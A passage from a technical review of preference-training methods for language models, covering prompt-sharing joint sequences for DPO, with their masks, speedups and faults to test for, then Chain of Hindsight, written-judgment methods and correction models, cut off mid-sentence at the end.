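This seems to conflict with the case for minimal revisions, which are near misses by design, and with the large gain Pan and colleagues got from mixing in the model's own responses. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Cai and colleagues had verified every label, and passing a test doesn't depend on style, so irrelevant differences between the responses could do less harm than on AlpacaEval. Their student models had already learned from the source of the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues used general instructions and replaced only 10 to 20% of the data.

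None of these studies compares revised pairs with small-model failures on the same prompts. For tasks with checkable answers, failures from a smaller model take little compute to generate and have stronger evidence behind them. For open-ended writing, where a judge may reward style, the case for closely matched pairs is stronger. Cai and colleagues also found that margins and likelihood curves during training did not predict which source would work best, so developers have to compare the trained models on the task itself.

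## Putting both responses in one sequence without changing the loss

Training several models to find the best source of rejected responses multiplies the compute needed. A masked joint sequence reduces the compute for each run without changing the loss, because the model processes each prompt once instead of twice.

### The layout, the mask and the positions

The table shows the layout and the mask for a toy pair with two prompt tokens (P1, P2), two chosen tokens (C1, C2) and two rejected tokens (R1, R2). Each row shows which tokens the token on the left can attend to. A dot marks allowed attention, and a cross marks attention that an ordinary causal mask would allow but this mask blocks.

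| Token | Position | P1 | P2 | C1 | C2 | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | ● | | | | | |
| P2 | 1 | ● | ● | | | | |
| C1 | 2 | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| C2 | 3 | ● | ● | ● | ● | | |
| R1 | 2 | ● | ● | × | × | ● | |
| R2 | 3 | ● | ● | × | × | ● | ● |

Wang and Hegde implement the mask as a rule for each pair of tokens. A token can attend to itself and to anything earlier in the sequence, except that tokens in the rejected response cannot attend to tokens in the chosen one. The chosen response needs no extra rule because the rejected response comes after it, and causal attention already hides later tokens.

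The model also uses each token's position number to work out word order. R1 has position 2, the same as C1, because in a separate sequence it would come directly after the prompt. If the numbering continued from the chosen response, R1 would have position 4, and the model would treat it as if two tokens stood between it and the prompt.

### Why the likelihoods and gradients match

In a language model, only attention combines information from different tokens. R1 enters the first layer with the same token and position number as in a separate sequence, and the mask lets it attend to the same tokens, so the layer's output for R1 is also the same. Each later layer takes the previous layer's output as input, so the same argument applies and the final probabilities are unchanged.

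The gradient also stays the same, even though the prompt now occurs once instead of twice. The prompt tokens have no loss of their own, but the responses depend on the prompt's keys and values, the vectors through which attention passes information between tokens. With separate sequences, the program sends a gradient back through each copy of the prompt and adds the results. With a joint sequence, it adds the gradients from both responses at the single copy and sends the sum back once. The results are equal because this backward calculation is linear, meaning that processing a sum gives the sum of the separate results.

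*Prefix Grouper* (Liu, Yue et al., 2025) proves the equivalence for any number of responses to one prompt. The proof assumes that the loss is a sum over tokens, which DPO's is not. The equivalence still holds for DPO because its gradient is the pair's weight times the difference between the gradients of two such sums, and the weight depends only on likelihoods, which are the same whether the responses share a sequence or not.

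The two losses are mathematically equal, but their computed values can differ slightly because computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, would also break the equality, because the two copies of a prompt would get different random choices. The trainer described in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation turns dropout off by default. The losses can also differ for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks. Training these models often includes a small extra loss that spreads tokens evenly among the subnetworks, and this loss can change when each prompt token counts once instead of twice.

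### How much computation it saves

Let the prompt have p tokens and each response c tokens. Two separate sequences contain 2(p + c) tokens, and the joint sequence contains p + 2c. Most of the model's work is proportional to the number of tokens, so the ideal speedup for that part is

token speedup = 2(p + c) / (p + 2c)

The work in attention depends on the number of token pairs. With causal attention, a sequence of n tokens has about n²/2 pairs, so two separate sequences have (p + c)². The joint sequence saves one copy of the prompt's attention to itself, which is p²/2 pairs. It saves none of the attention from the responses to the prompt, because each response still needs that. Dividing the two costs and multiplying top and bottom by 2 gives

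attention speedup = 2(p + c)² / (2(p + c)² − p²)

The table applies both formulas to a long prompt with short responses and to a short prompt with long responses.

| | p = 800, c = 200 | p = 200, c = 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, separate sequences | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Tokens, joint sequence | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| **Token speedup** | **1.67** | **1.11** |
| Attention pairs, separate sequences | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
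| Attention pairs, joint sequence, skipping blocked pairs | 680,000 | 980,000 |
| **Attention speedup** | **1.47** | **1.02** |
| Attention pairs, joint sequence, computing blocked pairs too | 720,000 | 1,620,000 |
| **Cost relative to separate sequences** | **0.72** | **1.62** |

The last two rows describe an implementation that computes attention between the two responses and then discards it. This wastes c² pairs, which correspond to the four crosses in the toy mask. With long responses, the waste far exceeds the saving, and attention takes 62% more computation than with separate sequences. The two methods break even at c ≈ 0.71p. Cho assumes such an implementation when warning that the method can increase the computation needed for training if responses are longer than prompts. If the program skips the blocked pairs, attention never takes more computation than with separate sequences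 in this count, although the saving can be tiny.

If f is the prompt's share of a single sequence, the token speedup simplifies to 2/(2 − f). In *PrefixFlow*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) collected typical shares for reinforcement learning tasks. The prompt made up 80–88% of the sequence when models answered questions from a fixed set of retrieved documents, but only 2–8% in mathematics and code reasoning, where responses ran to thousands of tokens. Pairs with these proportions would give token speedups of about 1.7 and 1.01–1.04, respectively. A developer training a reasoning model on long solutions therefore has little reason to use a joint sequence.

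The savings grow with the number of responses per prompt. With eight responses, the first example's token speedup would be 8,000/2,400 = 3.33. The general attention formula from Liu and colleagues agrees with the one above for two responses. *Periodic Asynchrony* (Lu and Luo, 2025) gives a more optimistic formula, which would put the first example's attention speedup at 1.92 instead of 1.47, because it counts attention from responses to the prompt at half the rate it uses for everything else.

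### What the experiments measured

Wang and Hegde trained with DPO on a single machine with eight H100 GPUs, using PyTorch 2.5 and code based on Hugging Face's TRL library. Their baseline used separate sequences and FlashAttention-3, a hand-optimized attention program that doesn't easily support custom masks. For the joint sequences they used FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that builds an attention program from a mask rule and skips fully masked blocks. They also tested both versions with packing, which puts several training examples into one sequence to avoid padding. With packing, the mask must also keep different examples apart.

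In the table, the token speedup comes from applying the formula above to each dataset's median ratio of prompt length to response length. The last two columns compare joint with separate sequences, first without packing and then with both packed.

| Dataset | Median length in tokens | Prompt ÷ response | Token speedup, formula | Measured speedup | Measured speedup with packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
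| Capybara | 1,160 | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| HH-RLHF | 186 | 2.15 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| MetaMath-DPO | 872 | 3.91 | 1.66 | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| TLDR | 416 | 11.14 | 1.85 | 1.12 | 1.35 |
| Tulu-Helpsteer | 775 | 6.34 | 1.76 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 409 | 0.42 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.17 |

Wang and Hegde summarize these results as speedups of 1.1 to 1.5 times without packing and 1.3 to 1.6 times with it, but the second range leaves out UltraFeedback. The speedups fall furthest below the formula's predictions on HH-RLHF and TLDR, whose sequences are short. With short sequences, the GPU spends more of its time on fixed overhead, such as loading the model's weights from memory, and removing tokens doesn't reduce that overhead. Packing makes the sequences longer, which is probably why it helps these two datasets most.

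Because FlexAttention is slower, joint sequences matched or beat FlashAttention-3 only when the prompt was at least eight times as long as the response, in a test of the attention operation alone with Mistral 7B's dimensions. This had little effect on total training time, because attention was a small part of it.

Packing saved more time than sharing the prompt. On HH-RLHF, packing alone raised the baseline from 33.7 to 109.8 pairs per second, a 3.3x speedup, and on the other datasets the speedup ranged from 1.4x to 2.5x. *LIONs* (2024) supports this with a different setup, a DPO run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using four A100 GPUs. Removing the padding cut training from 15.72 to 11.40 hours, although each prompt still appeared twice. For a developer whose code still pads its batches, removing the padding is a better first step than sharing the prompt.

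Wang and Hegde checked quality by training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback at four batch sizes. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, models trained with packing and joint sequences scored 7.0 to 7.4, and those trained the ordinary way scored 7.0 to 7.2. These scores rule out serious damage, but a benchmark this coarse could easily miss a small error in the mask.

### Checking the claims for preference packing

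Cho tested preference packing, which uses the same layout, on one GPU with LoRA. The tests used a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for two text datasets and a 0.5-billion-parameter model for questions about images. The table gives average lengths in tokens, and memory and time relative to ordinary DPO.

| Dataset | Prompt | Longer response | Shorter response | Peak memory | Training time | "Effective time" |
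|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 228 | 251 | 130 | 0.671 | 0.801 | 0.537 |
| Capybara | 721 | 469 | 331 | 0.802 | 0.780 | 0.626 |
| RLAIF-V (images) | 600 | 110 | 90 | 0.635 | 0.798 | 0.507 |

Measured training time fell by 20–22%. The paper's headline reduction of at least 37% comes from the last column, which is the memory ratio multiplied by the time ratio (0.671 × 0.801 = 0.537 for Orca). The reasoning is that a developer can use the freed memory for larger batches and finish sooner. But Cho did not time runs with larger batches, and multiplying the ratios assumes that larger batches would cut training time in proportion to the memory saved. Larger batches don't speed up a GPU that is already fully busy, so 20–22% is the safer estimate.

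The paper's conclusion also gives the memory reduction as up to 80%, but the largest saving in the table is 36.5%, on the image dataset. The 80% may come from misreading Capybara's ratio of 0.802, which is a saving of about 20%.

Even the measured time savings are smaller than expected from the average lengths. If time were proportional to tokens, including padding in the ordinary version, the savings would be about 36% for the two text datasets and 44% for the image one. Fixed overhead is a plausible reason, since it takes up a large share of the time with such small models.

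Cho also trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the Tülu 3 preference data, which has more than 300,000 samples, using several machines. Preference packing alone made training 1.53 times as fast. Batch sorting, which groups samples of similar length so that no GPU waits for another to finish a long one, made it 2.62 times as fast alone and 3.22 times as fast with packing. Packing thus made a run that already used sorting 23% faster. If the gains were independent, the two together would have made training about 4.0 times as fast. Part of the speedup from packing probably comes from less padding and waiting, which sorting also reduces.

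### Faster attention and other arrangements

The speed penalty of a custom mask has fallen since Wang and Hegde's experiments. *FlashMask-3* (2026) reports 55% more throughput than FlexAttention, averaged over many masks and sequence lengths. In *CuBridge*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used language models to adapt expert-written attention code to new masks, including one for responses that share a question. On an H100, the resulting programs ran 1.26 to 1.66 times as fast as FlexAttention. These figures cover attention alone, so if attention takes 20% of a training step, making it 1.55 times as fast shortens the step by only about 7%.

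Liu and colleagues avoid the custom mask by splitting attention into two calls. The first call handles the prompt tokens, and the second lets each response attend to the prompt and itself. The prompt still goes through the rest of the model only once, and existing attention programs can run both calls.

Li and colleagues classify Wang and Hegde's method as a single-machine design. Cho's 72B run shows that it can also work across machines, at least when they divide up the model's weights and each GPU processes whole sequences. The problem Li and colleagues describe occurs when a trainer splits one sequence across GPUs, because prompt and response tokens need different amounts of work under this method, or when it gives each GPU a few layers, because that setup works best with many small batches.

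Their own system processes the prompt first and stores its keys and values. It then trains on the responses in separate batches, adding up the gradients that reach the prompt, and finishes with a single backward pass through the prompt. This made training 1.90 times as fast overall on a reinforcement learning task with long documents. That task had a group of responses for each prompt, so a DPO run with only two would gain less.

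### Faults to test for

Mistakes in a joint sequence can go unnoticed because the loss usually still falls. If the mask is missing or the attention implementation ignores it, the rejected response can attend to the chosen one, and the program computes p(y− | x, y+) instead of p(y− | x). The chosen response comes first, so its likelihood stays correct. An error in only the rejected response's likelihood therefore points to this masking fault or to wrong positions.

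Replacing a word in the chosen response with another of the same token length can distinguish these two errors. The rejected response's log-likelihood should not change, and if it does, the rejected response is attending to the chosen one. If the log-likelihood changes only when the chosen response changes length, the position numbers probably don't restart. With p = 800 and c = 200, the rejected response would then start at position 1,000 instead of 800. This error grows with the length of the chosen response, so a test on very short pairs may miss it.

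Boundaries are the easiest part to get wrong. Training code normally compares the model's output at each position with the next token in the sequence. In a joint sequence, the token just before the rejected response is the end token of the chosen one, but the first rejected token must be compared with the output at the end of the prompt, which also scores the first chosen token. Lu and Luo describe discarding the prompt's outputs before computing the loss, but a programmer who takes this literally would discard that final output too. In the Australian example, leaving out the first token of the rejected response would change its log-likelihood from −1.65 to −0.96.

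The program must also add up each response's tokens separately. *psRL* (2026), which shares prompts in reinforcement learning for agents, uses a second mask in the loss so that each token counts only toward its own sequence.

A length limit that suits separate sequences can also cut off most of the rejected response in a joint sequence. Hugging Face's trainer keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of a sequence by default. If a prompt has 800 tokens and each response has 200, the two separate sequences have 1,000 tokens each and fit, but the joint sequence has 1,200. Truncating it to 1,024 would keep the whole chosen response but only 24 tokens of the rejected one.

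The most reliable test compares the joint version with ordinary separate sequences on the same pairs:

1. Choose pairs of different lengths, including some where the rejected response is longer and some where it is shorter.
2. Turn off dropout and run both versions in 32-bit precision.
3. Compare the log-probability of every response token, since errors in a sum can cancel out.
4. Compare the gradients of the loss as well. A program that stores the prompt's keys and values as if for text generation, and blocks gradients through them, gets every likelihood right and still trains the model incorrectly.
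5. Swap the order of the two responses in the joint sequence and check that nothing changes.

Rounding differences are larger in the 16-bit formats common in training, and no single threshold suits every model, so a useful baseline is how much the ordinary version's results change when the same pairs are batched differently.

The usual check that the first loss is 0.693 does not find these faults if the policy and the reference model run through the same faulty code, because the errors cancel. The check is much more useful if the stored reference log-likelihoods come from the two-sequence version. Every pair should then start with a margin of zero, apart from rounding, and any larger difference reveals an error in the joint version.

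### Support in training libraries

Hugging Face's TRL documentation, from when version 1.10.0 was the latest stable release, lists no option for sharing a prompt between the two responses. It does list a "padding-free" option, which joins all the sequences in a batch into one and requires FlashAttention 2 or 3. Like the method in *LIONs*, this option removes padding but keeps both copies of each prompt.

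An add-on called *Flash Preference* provides replacements for TRL's DPO and reward-model trainers, and can be added to a custom training program with one extra line. It finds the shared beginning of the sequences automatically. The developers list tests on Llama, Gemma, Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and two Qwen models that process images. The list does not include Qwen 3, which Hugging Face uses in its DPO example, so a developer with a newer model should run the comparison test before relying on the add-on. Wang and Hegde have also published their code.

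Developers who are short of memory rather than time can instead run the chosen and rejected sequences through the model in separate passes. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that its developers did this for a 70-billion-parameter model and also stored the reference log-likelihoods in advance. Together these changes lowered peak memory and gave nearly identical losses, without a custom mask.

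## Training on both responses as one continuous text

Chain of Hindsight (CoH), which Liu and colleagues released in February 2023, a few months before DPO, deliberately lets one response attend to the other. In a masked joint sequence, this would be a bug. CoH needs no reference model, reward model or comparison of likelihoods. Its loss is the SFT loss with some tokens left out.

### How to run it

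The training data contains texts in both orders, "Bad: It is Sydney. Good: It is Canberra." and "Good: It is Canberra. Bad: It is Sydney." The labels can also be longer phrases. In the instructions for the code by Liu and colleagues, the label "An helpful answer:" comes before an answer from the finished model.

The program computes the usual next-token loss on the responses but not on the feedback words. The developer supplies "Good" or "Bad" when using the model, so the model doesn't need to predict them.

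Two answers to the same question often share many words, so the model could predict much of the later answer by copying the earlier one. Suppose that with "Bad: It is Sydney." in the context, the model gives "It" a probability of 0.95, "Canberra" 0.8, and "is", the full stop and the end token 0.98 each. The log-likelihood of the right answer is then −0.34, compared with −1.87 when the context contains only the question. "Canberra" accounts for about two thirds of the remaining loss. This is partly an advantage because it concentrates training on the word that differs, but the model gets very little training in starting an answer without a draft to copy.

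Liu and colleagues try to discourage copying by hiding a random 0–5% of the past tokens during training. Even at 5%, this would leave a five-token draft intact 77% of the time and hide only about five tokens of a 100-token draft. Copying becomes less reliable but remains a good strategy for most tokens.

They also add a second loss on ordinary pretraining text to keep the model from overfitting to the templates and losing its general ability. The example in their instructions uses C4, a large collection of web pages.

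At use, the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia? Good:", normally with no bad answer in it.

### Which response carries the loss

With the labels written as conditions, the joint log-likelihood splits as follows:

bad answer first: log p(y− | x, Bad) + log p(y+ | x, Bad, y−, Good)

good answer first: log p(y+ | x, Good) + log p(y− | x, Good, y+, Bad)

The paper is unclear about which of these terms the model trains on. One sentence applies the loss to every token that isn't feedback, which includes both responses, but another suggests that it applies only to the last response. The code's instructions support the first reading. They describe a variant that trains on single labelled responses as "not predicting sequence of outputs", which implies that the standard version does predict the whole sequence. This inference rests on only one phrase, however. The difference matters, so anyone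 reimplementing the method should choose between the readings deliberately.

The instructions also list a default mix of four data formats, named p, n, np and pn. The letters stand for positive and negative feedback, so the mix apparently includes single responses and pairs in both orders. The table shows what each format would train under the two readings.

| Format | Text after the question | Trained if the loss covers both responses | Trained if it covers only the last |
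|---|---|---|---|
| p | Good: y+ | p(y+ given x, Good) | p(y+ given x, Good) |
| n | Bad: y− | p(y− given x, Bad) | p(y− given x, Bad) |
| np | Bad: y− Good: y+ | p(y− given x, Bad) and p(y+ given x, Bad, y−, Good) | p(y+ given x, Bad, y−, Good) |
| pn | Good: y+ Bad: y− | p(y+ given x, Good) and p(y− given x, Good, y+, Bad) | p(y− given x, Good, y+, Bad) |

At inference, the model needs p(y+ | x, Good). The single-response format trains this probability directly, but the format that puts the bad answer first never does, under either reading. A developer who copies only the paper's "Bad … Good …" template and leaves out the rest of the training mix would be using a different method, and probably a worse one.

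The model may learn very little from the mismatched term, as an artificial case shows. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, A and B, every pair contains both, and annotators prefer A 80% of the time. When the bad answer comes first, 80% of the texts read "Bad: B Good: A" and 20% read "Bad: A Good: B". The bad answer always determines the good one, so the model can bring the loss on the last response to zero by learning to give the other answer. This rule would work equally well if the annotators had chosen their labels at random.

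The first response contains all the information about the preference. To predict it, the model has to learn that B follows "Bad" 80% of the time or, in the reverse order, that A follows "Good" 80% of the time. If the loss covers only the last response, the model never trains on this prediction and learns nothing from the joint texts about which answer people prefer. Real questions have many possible answers, so the later response does carry some information about quality. But when two responses differ in one place, they are close to the artificial case.

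Putting the loss on both responses also trains the model to write bad answers. In the example, p(A | x, Good) should become 80% and p(A | x, Bad) 20%. If the model ignored the labels, it would learn the average of the two, 50%, and the annotators' work would be wasted. If it used the labels only partly, p(A | x, Good) would end up between 50% and 80%. Restricting the loss to the last response doesn't remove this risk, because the last response is the bad one in half of the joint texts.

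### Imitating good answers and maximizing reward

Without the joint texts, CoH becomes conditional SFT, which trains on single responses, each preceded by a label. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) proposes a closely related method called Hindsight Instruction Relabeling. It uses feedback on an output to rewrite the instruction, so that a failed attempt becomes a correct example of a different instruction. On 12 BigBench reasoning tasks, the method beat its baselines and matched or exceeded SFT.

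Conditional SFT learns to reproduce the responses that carry a given label, in the proportions in which they occur. If the reference model generated the responses, the result after unlimited training is

p(y | x, Good) = p_ref(y | x) × P(Good | x, y) / P(Good | x)

where P(Good | x, y) is the probability that response y gets the label "Good". In the example with two answers, the reference model finds A and B equally likely, and A wins 80% of the comparisons. The trained model therefore answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time.

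DPO aims instead at the distribution that multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β). Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 80% implies that A's reward is higher by log 4, so the optimal policy prefers A by a ratio of

exp(log 4 / β) = 4^(1/β)

That is 4 to 1 at β = 1, the same as for conditional SFT. At β = 0.5 it is 16 to 1, and at β = 0.1 it is 1,048,576 to 1.

The better target depends on why 20% of annotators preferred B. If A and B differ in tone and a fifth of people like B better, a model that sometimes answers B reflects real tastes, and DPO at β = 0.1 would almost eliminate B. If A is "Canberra", B is "Sydney" and a fifth of the annotators made a mistake, conditional SFT trains the model to answer "Sydney" one time in five.

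A developer can also sharpen the distribution when generating text. Sampling at temperature T divides the logits by T, and for one-token answers this turns a ratio of 4 into 4^(1/T), the same formula with T in place of β. So a conditional model at temperature 0.1 would prefer A as strongly as the DPO optimum at β = 0.1. For longer answers the match is only approximate, because temperature acts on each token separately.

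Imitation does have an advantage over DPO, because it specifies how probable the good answers should be. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a counterexample with three possible responses, one of which is missing from the preference data. DPO can minimize its loss with a policy that gives the chosen response 10%, the rejected one 0% and the missing one 90%. Under conditional SFT, this policy would have a loss of −log 0.1 = 2.30 on the chosen response, and moving the missing response's 90% to the chosen one would reduce that loss to zero. The likelihood displacement that DPO allows, where probability moves away from the chosen response, therefore can't lower the loss on a labelled good answer, although training on the bad answers can still interfere through the shared parameters.

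### Whether reading the other response changes the target

It seems plausible that a model which sees both answers side by side would learn a stronger preference than one which sees them separately. The loss doesn't ask for one. Suppose the reference model generates both responses independently and the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. After unlimited training, the probability of a good response that follows a given bad one is proportional to

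p_ref(y+ | x) × σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−))

The model still reproduces frequencies, but now those with which responses beat the one in the context. The factor σ can't exceed 1, however high the reward, while DPO's factor exp(r/β) has no upper limit.

The table shows how strongly the trained model should favor the better of two candidate answers, depending on the quality of the bad response already in its context. As before, the reference model assigns the two candidates equal probability, and their rewards differ by log 4.

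| Bad response in the context | Win rates of the two candidates against it | Preference for the better candidate |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the worse candidate | 80% and 50% | 1.6 to 1 |
| As good as the better candidate | 50% and 20% | 2.5 to 1 |
| Far better than both | Both close to 0%, in a ratio of almost 4 to 1 | Almost 4 to 1 |

The ratio depends on the rejected response because being preferred to a strong response is better evidence of quality than being preferred to a weak one. It never exceeds 4 to 1, which is DPO's optimum at β = 1. The same limit applies to conditional SFT on independently sampled pairs, whose target averages over the possible rejected responses. So putting the rejected response in the context changes which preference the model learns, but can't make that preference nearly as sharp as DPO's optimum at its usual settings.

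*Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without this calculation. The survey describes CoH as a way for the model to learn from the contrast in meaning between the two responses, but considers such prompting methods insufficient to make the model recognize distinctions in human preference.

The calculation assumes a model that fits the training data perfectly. With finite data, training on a wrong and a right answer together might still improve a real model's answers to new questions, even though the target for each training question is no sharper.

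### What the 2023 experiments found

Liu and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The training data combined three sets of human comparisons, covering dialogues, summaries of Reddit posts and answers from WebGPT, a question-answering system with web search. The team hired 75 raters to compare outputs in pairs, with ties allowed. The code's instructions recommend pairwise comparison as more reliable than rating several methods at once.

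On summaries, the raters preferred CoH to RLHF in 45.3% of comparisons and RLHF to CoH in 30.8%. On dialogue, they preferred CoH in 36.9% and RLHF in 23.4%. Excluding ties, which made up about 40% of the dialogue comparisons, they preferred CoH around 60% of the time on both tasks. That is a solid advantage over one implementation of RLHF on a model from 2021, at a time when reinforcement learning was hard to run well outside the large laboratories.

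Conditional SFT is the more useful baseline for measuring what the second response adds, because it uses the labels but never shows the model two responses together. CoH beat it on summaries by 42.3% to 29.6%, nearly the same advantage as over RLHF. This is the best evidence that joint texts help in a way the calculation above doesn't capture. It isn't conclusive, because the default CoH mix contains each response three times, once alone and once in each order of the pair, while conditional SFT uses it only once. Some of the gain could come from more training on the same responses.

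The wording of the feedback mattered much less. Liu and colleagues trained a version with binary feedback instead of natural-language phrases and asked raters to compare summaries from the two versions. The version with language feedback won 14.1% of the comparisons and the binary version won 11.6%; the remaining three quarters or so were ties. According to a March 2023 entry in the code's changelog, simpler templates also kept "similar performance". A developer who wants to try CoH can probably start with "Good" and "Bad".

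Model size mattered more. CoH did slightly worse than SFT on the smallest models and overtook it as the models grew. One likely reason is that CoH requires the model to connect a label with the text after it and to compare that text with an earlier answer. Models with a few hundred million parameters are poor at both, and a model that can't use the label learns to write bad answers along with good ones. Almost all current models are larger than this, so the deficit on small models is no longer a strong argument against CoH, but that doesn't show that CoH kept improving relative to SFT at larger sizes.

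### Tests against pairwise methods

The 2023 experiments didn't include DPO. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) supplied the missing comparison in its tests of its own method, PRO. PRO scores each response separately by its average log-probability per token. It trains the model to score the best response above all the others, then the second best above the rest, and so on. It also adds an SFT term on the best response. With two responses, PRO is a pairwise method.

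They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF with each method. They scored the answers with a reward model not used in training and with BLEU, which measures overlap in wording with reference answers. They then repeated the test on two expanded datasets. One added a third response to each prompt from Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, and the other added one from ChatGPT.

| Method | BLEU | Reward | Reward, harmlessness prompts only | Reward, with Alpaca responses | Reward, with ChatGPT responses |
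|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, untrained | 13.13 | 38.94 | 51.16 | – | – |
| SFT | 21.80 | 48.83 | 55.96 | – | – |
| RLHF | 21.19 | 48.93 | 55.05 | 57.28 | 58.65 |
| CoH | 24.06 | 45.00 | 45.47 | 47.15 | 55.58 |
| DPO | 22.62 | 52.75 | 54.43 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| PRO | 21.54 | 55.35 | 62.96 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

CoH had the lowest reward of all the trained models on every version of the dataset, 7.8 to 12.1 points below DPO. On the original data, it also had the highest BLEU score. One would expect both results from a method that imitates text and only weakly separates good responses from bad ones, although BLEU is a crude measure for open-ended dialogue.

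CoH's most worrying result is on the harmlessness prompts, where it scored 5.7 points below the starting model, while SFT on the chosen responses alone scored 4.8 points above it. The rejected responses to these prompts are often harmful, and CoH trains the model to produce them under a negative label. The model could also become more likely to produce them under the positive label, which would explain the lower score, but Song and colleagues did not test for this. They could have trained on the same texts with no loss on the rejected responses to find out.

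These results also put CoH below RLHF, the reverse of what the human raters found on dialogue. The two studies used different base models, implementations and judges, so we can't tell which difference explains the conflict. Song and colleagues had an interest in PRO doing well, but that interest doesn't explain why DPO beat CoH by such a wide margin. CoH also has an extra way to fail, because its quality depends on using the same label when generating a response as in training.

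More recent work has mostly stopped comparing CoH with DPO. The eight methods that Gorbatovski and colleagues compared under one recipe don't include CoH. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), which trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback prompts, compares its new method mainly with DPO, SimPO and another pairwise method, RDPO. The new method's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is 25.15%, compared with 24.60% for DPO. That difference of 0.55 percentage points is much smaller than the gap Song and colleagues found. Most of the direct evidence comparing CoH with DPO still comes from LLaMA-7B, a model from early 2023.

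Deng and colleagues still use this layout in mathematics training. A model there can produce its own wrong attempt before the right one, so its context may actually contain an earlier mistake when it is used.

### Written judgments in the sequence

A label such as "Bad" doesn't tell the model what is wrong. A written judgment can, for instance "The city is wrong; Sydney is the largest city but not the capital." Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reasons to Reject?*, compared several ways to train on a prompt x, a single response y and a judgment j of that response. The layouts raise the same problem of order as CoH:

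- **Forward prediction** trains on x, then y, then j. The judgment comes last, so it can't inform the response, and the model learns to write y from the bare prompt even when the judgment calls it wrong.
- **Hindsight** trains on x, then j, then y. The model learns to write a response that fits the judgment, as in conditional SFT but with a much more detailed label.
- **Imitation learning from language feedback** has the model use j to improve y, and then trains it to produce the improved response from x alone. A second version uses the improved and original responses as a preference pair for DPO.

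Xu and colleagues object that hindsight uses unsatisfactory responses as targets, which they think "inevitably increases the risk" of producing more of them. A model that separated its labels perfectly could avoid this risk, but the results below suggest that real models don't separate them perfectly.

Their alternative, contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT), uses the judgment to find the mistake. The program runs the same bad response through the model twice, once after the real negative judgment j− and once after a false positive one j+. A token counts as inappropriate if

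p(token | x, j−) − λ × p(token | x, j+) > 0

Suppose "Sydney" has a probability of 0.9 after the criticism and 0.5 after the false praise, while "is" has 0.95 in both cases. With λ = 1.2, "Sydney" scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and counts as inappropriate, while "is" scores 0.95 − 1.14 = −0.19 and doesn't. A λ above 1 keeps the program from flagging tokens whose probability hardly changes.

For the tokens that pass, CUT applies ordinary SFT. For each inappropriate token it uses an unlikelihood loss, which falls as the token becomes less probable:

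−α × p(token | x, j−)^γ × log(1 − p(token | x))

With α = γ = 1 and a probability of 0.5 for "Sydney" after the bare question, the loss is 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62. If training lowers that probability to 0.1, the loss drops to 0.09. The loss approaches zero as the probability does, so there is no reward for lowering the probability indefinitely, unlike in the crude method that made a model repeat "when".

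CUT lowers p(token | x), with no judgment in the context. The judgment helps locate the error, but the correction applies when the model sees only the prompt, as it will in use, so this part of the loss avoids CoH's mismatch. Another term trains on good responses from the prompt alone and on bad responses only after their judgments, so it again uses hindsight for the bad ones.

Xu and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 1,317 judgments. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model from 2022. In a separate summarization experiment, they measured ROUGE-1, the word overlap with reference texts.

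| Method | Base model, win rate | Chat model, win rate | Chat model, TruthfulQA | Base model, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.87 | 81.09 | 45.44 | 12.91 |
| Forward prediction | 7.11 | 33.21 | 37.69 | 42.42 |
| Hindsight | 10.22 | 36.67 | 39.01 | 38.33 |
| Improved responses, SFT | 4.01 | 79.31 | 45.65 | 28.51 |
| Improved responses, DPO | 3.11 | 83.22 | 51.51 | 11.31 |
| CUT | 61.06 | 90.73 | 52.58 | 45.39 |

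Hindsight cut the chat model's win rate by more than half. Forward prediction, the other method that trains directly on the original responses, lowered it by about as much, while SFT on improved responses lowered it by less than two points. The large drops may come from training on bad text. They may also occur because the original responses came from an existing dataset, while the model being trained wrote the improved ones itself. A well-tuned chat model can get worse by imitating another source's style, even when the text is acceptable.

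On the base model, hindsight was the best of the four alternatives to CUT, and in summarization it roughly tripled the ROUGE score. Imitating even mixed-quality examples may help a model that can't yet do a task, but it is riskier for one that already does the task well.

CUT's jump from 1.87% to 61.06% with so few examples is harder to interpret. A base model scores near zero mostly because it doesn't answer in the expected form, and surprisingly, none of the four alternatives corrected this. The settings used for those alternatives may have been poor. The chat model is a fairer test, and CUT beat the DPO version on it by 7.5 points. Over several rounds, Xu and colleagues also had the chat model answer new prompts and trained it on new judgments of those answers. Its win rate rose to 91.68%, less than a point above the result from the fixed dataset.

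## Training a model to rewrite the rejected response

Chain of Hindsight trains a model to write a good answer after a bad one, but at use the model normally gets only the question. A correction model always gets a draft to work on, so training and use match. In training, the rejected response is part of the input and the loss covers only the chosen one:

L = −log p(y+ | x, y−)

At inference time, one model drafts an answer to the question. The correction model then reads the question and the draft and writes the final answer. The rejected response is never a training target, so training doesn't directly teach the model to write bad answers.

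Many fresh drafts will be good, though. Let c be the share of drafts that are right, k the share of right drafts that stay right after correction, and f the share of wrong drafts that the corrector fixes. Then

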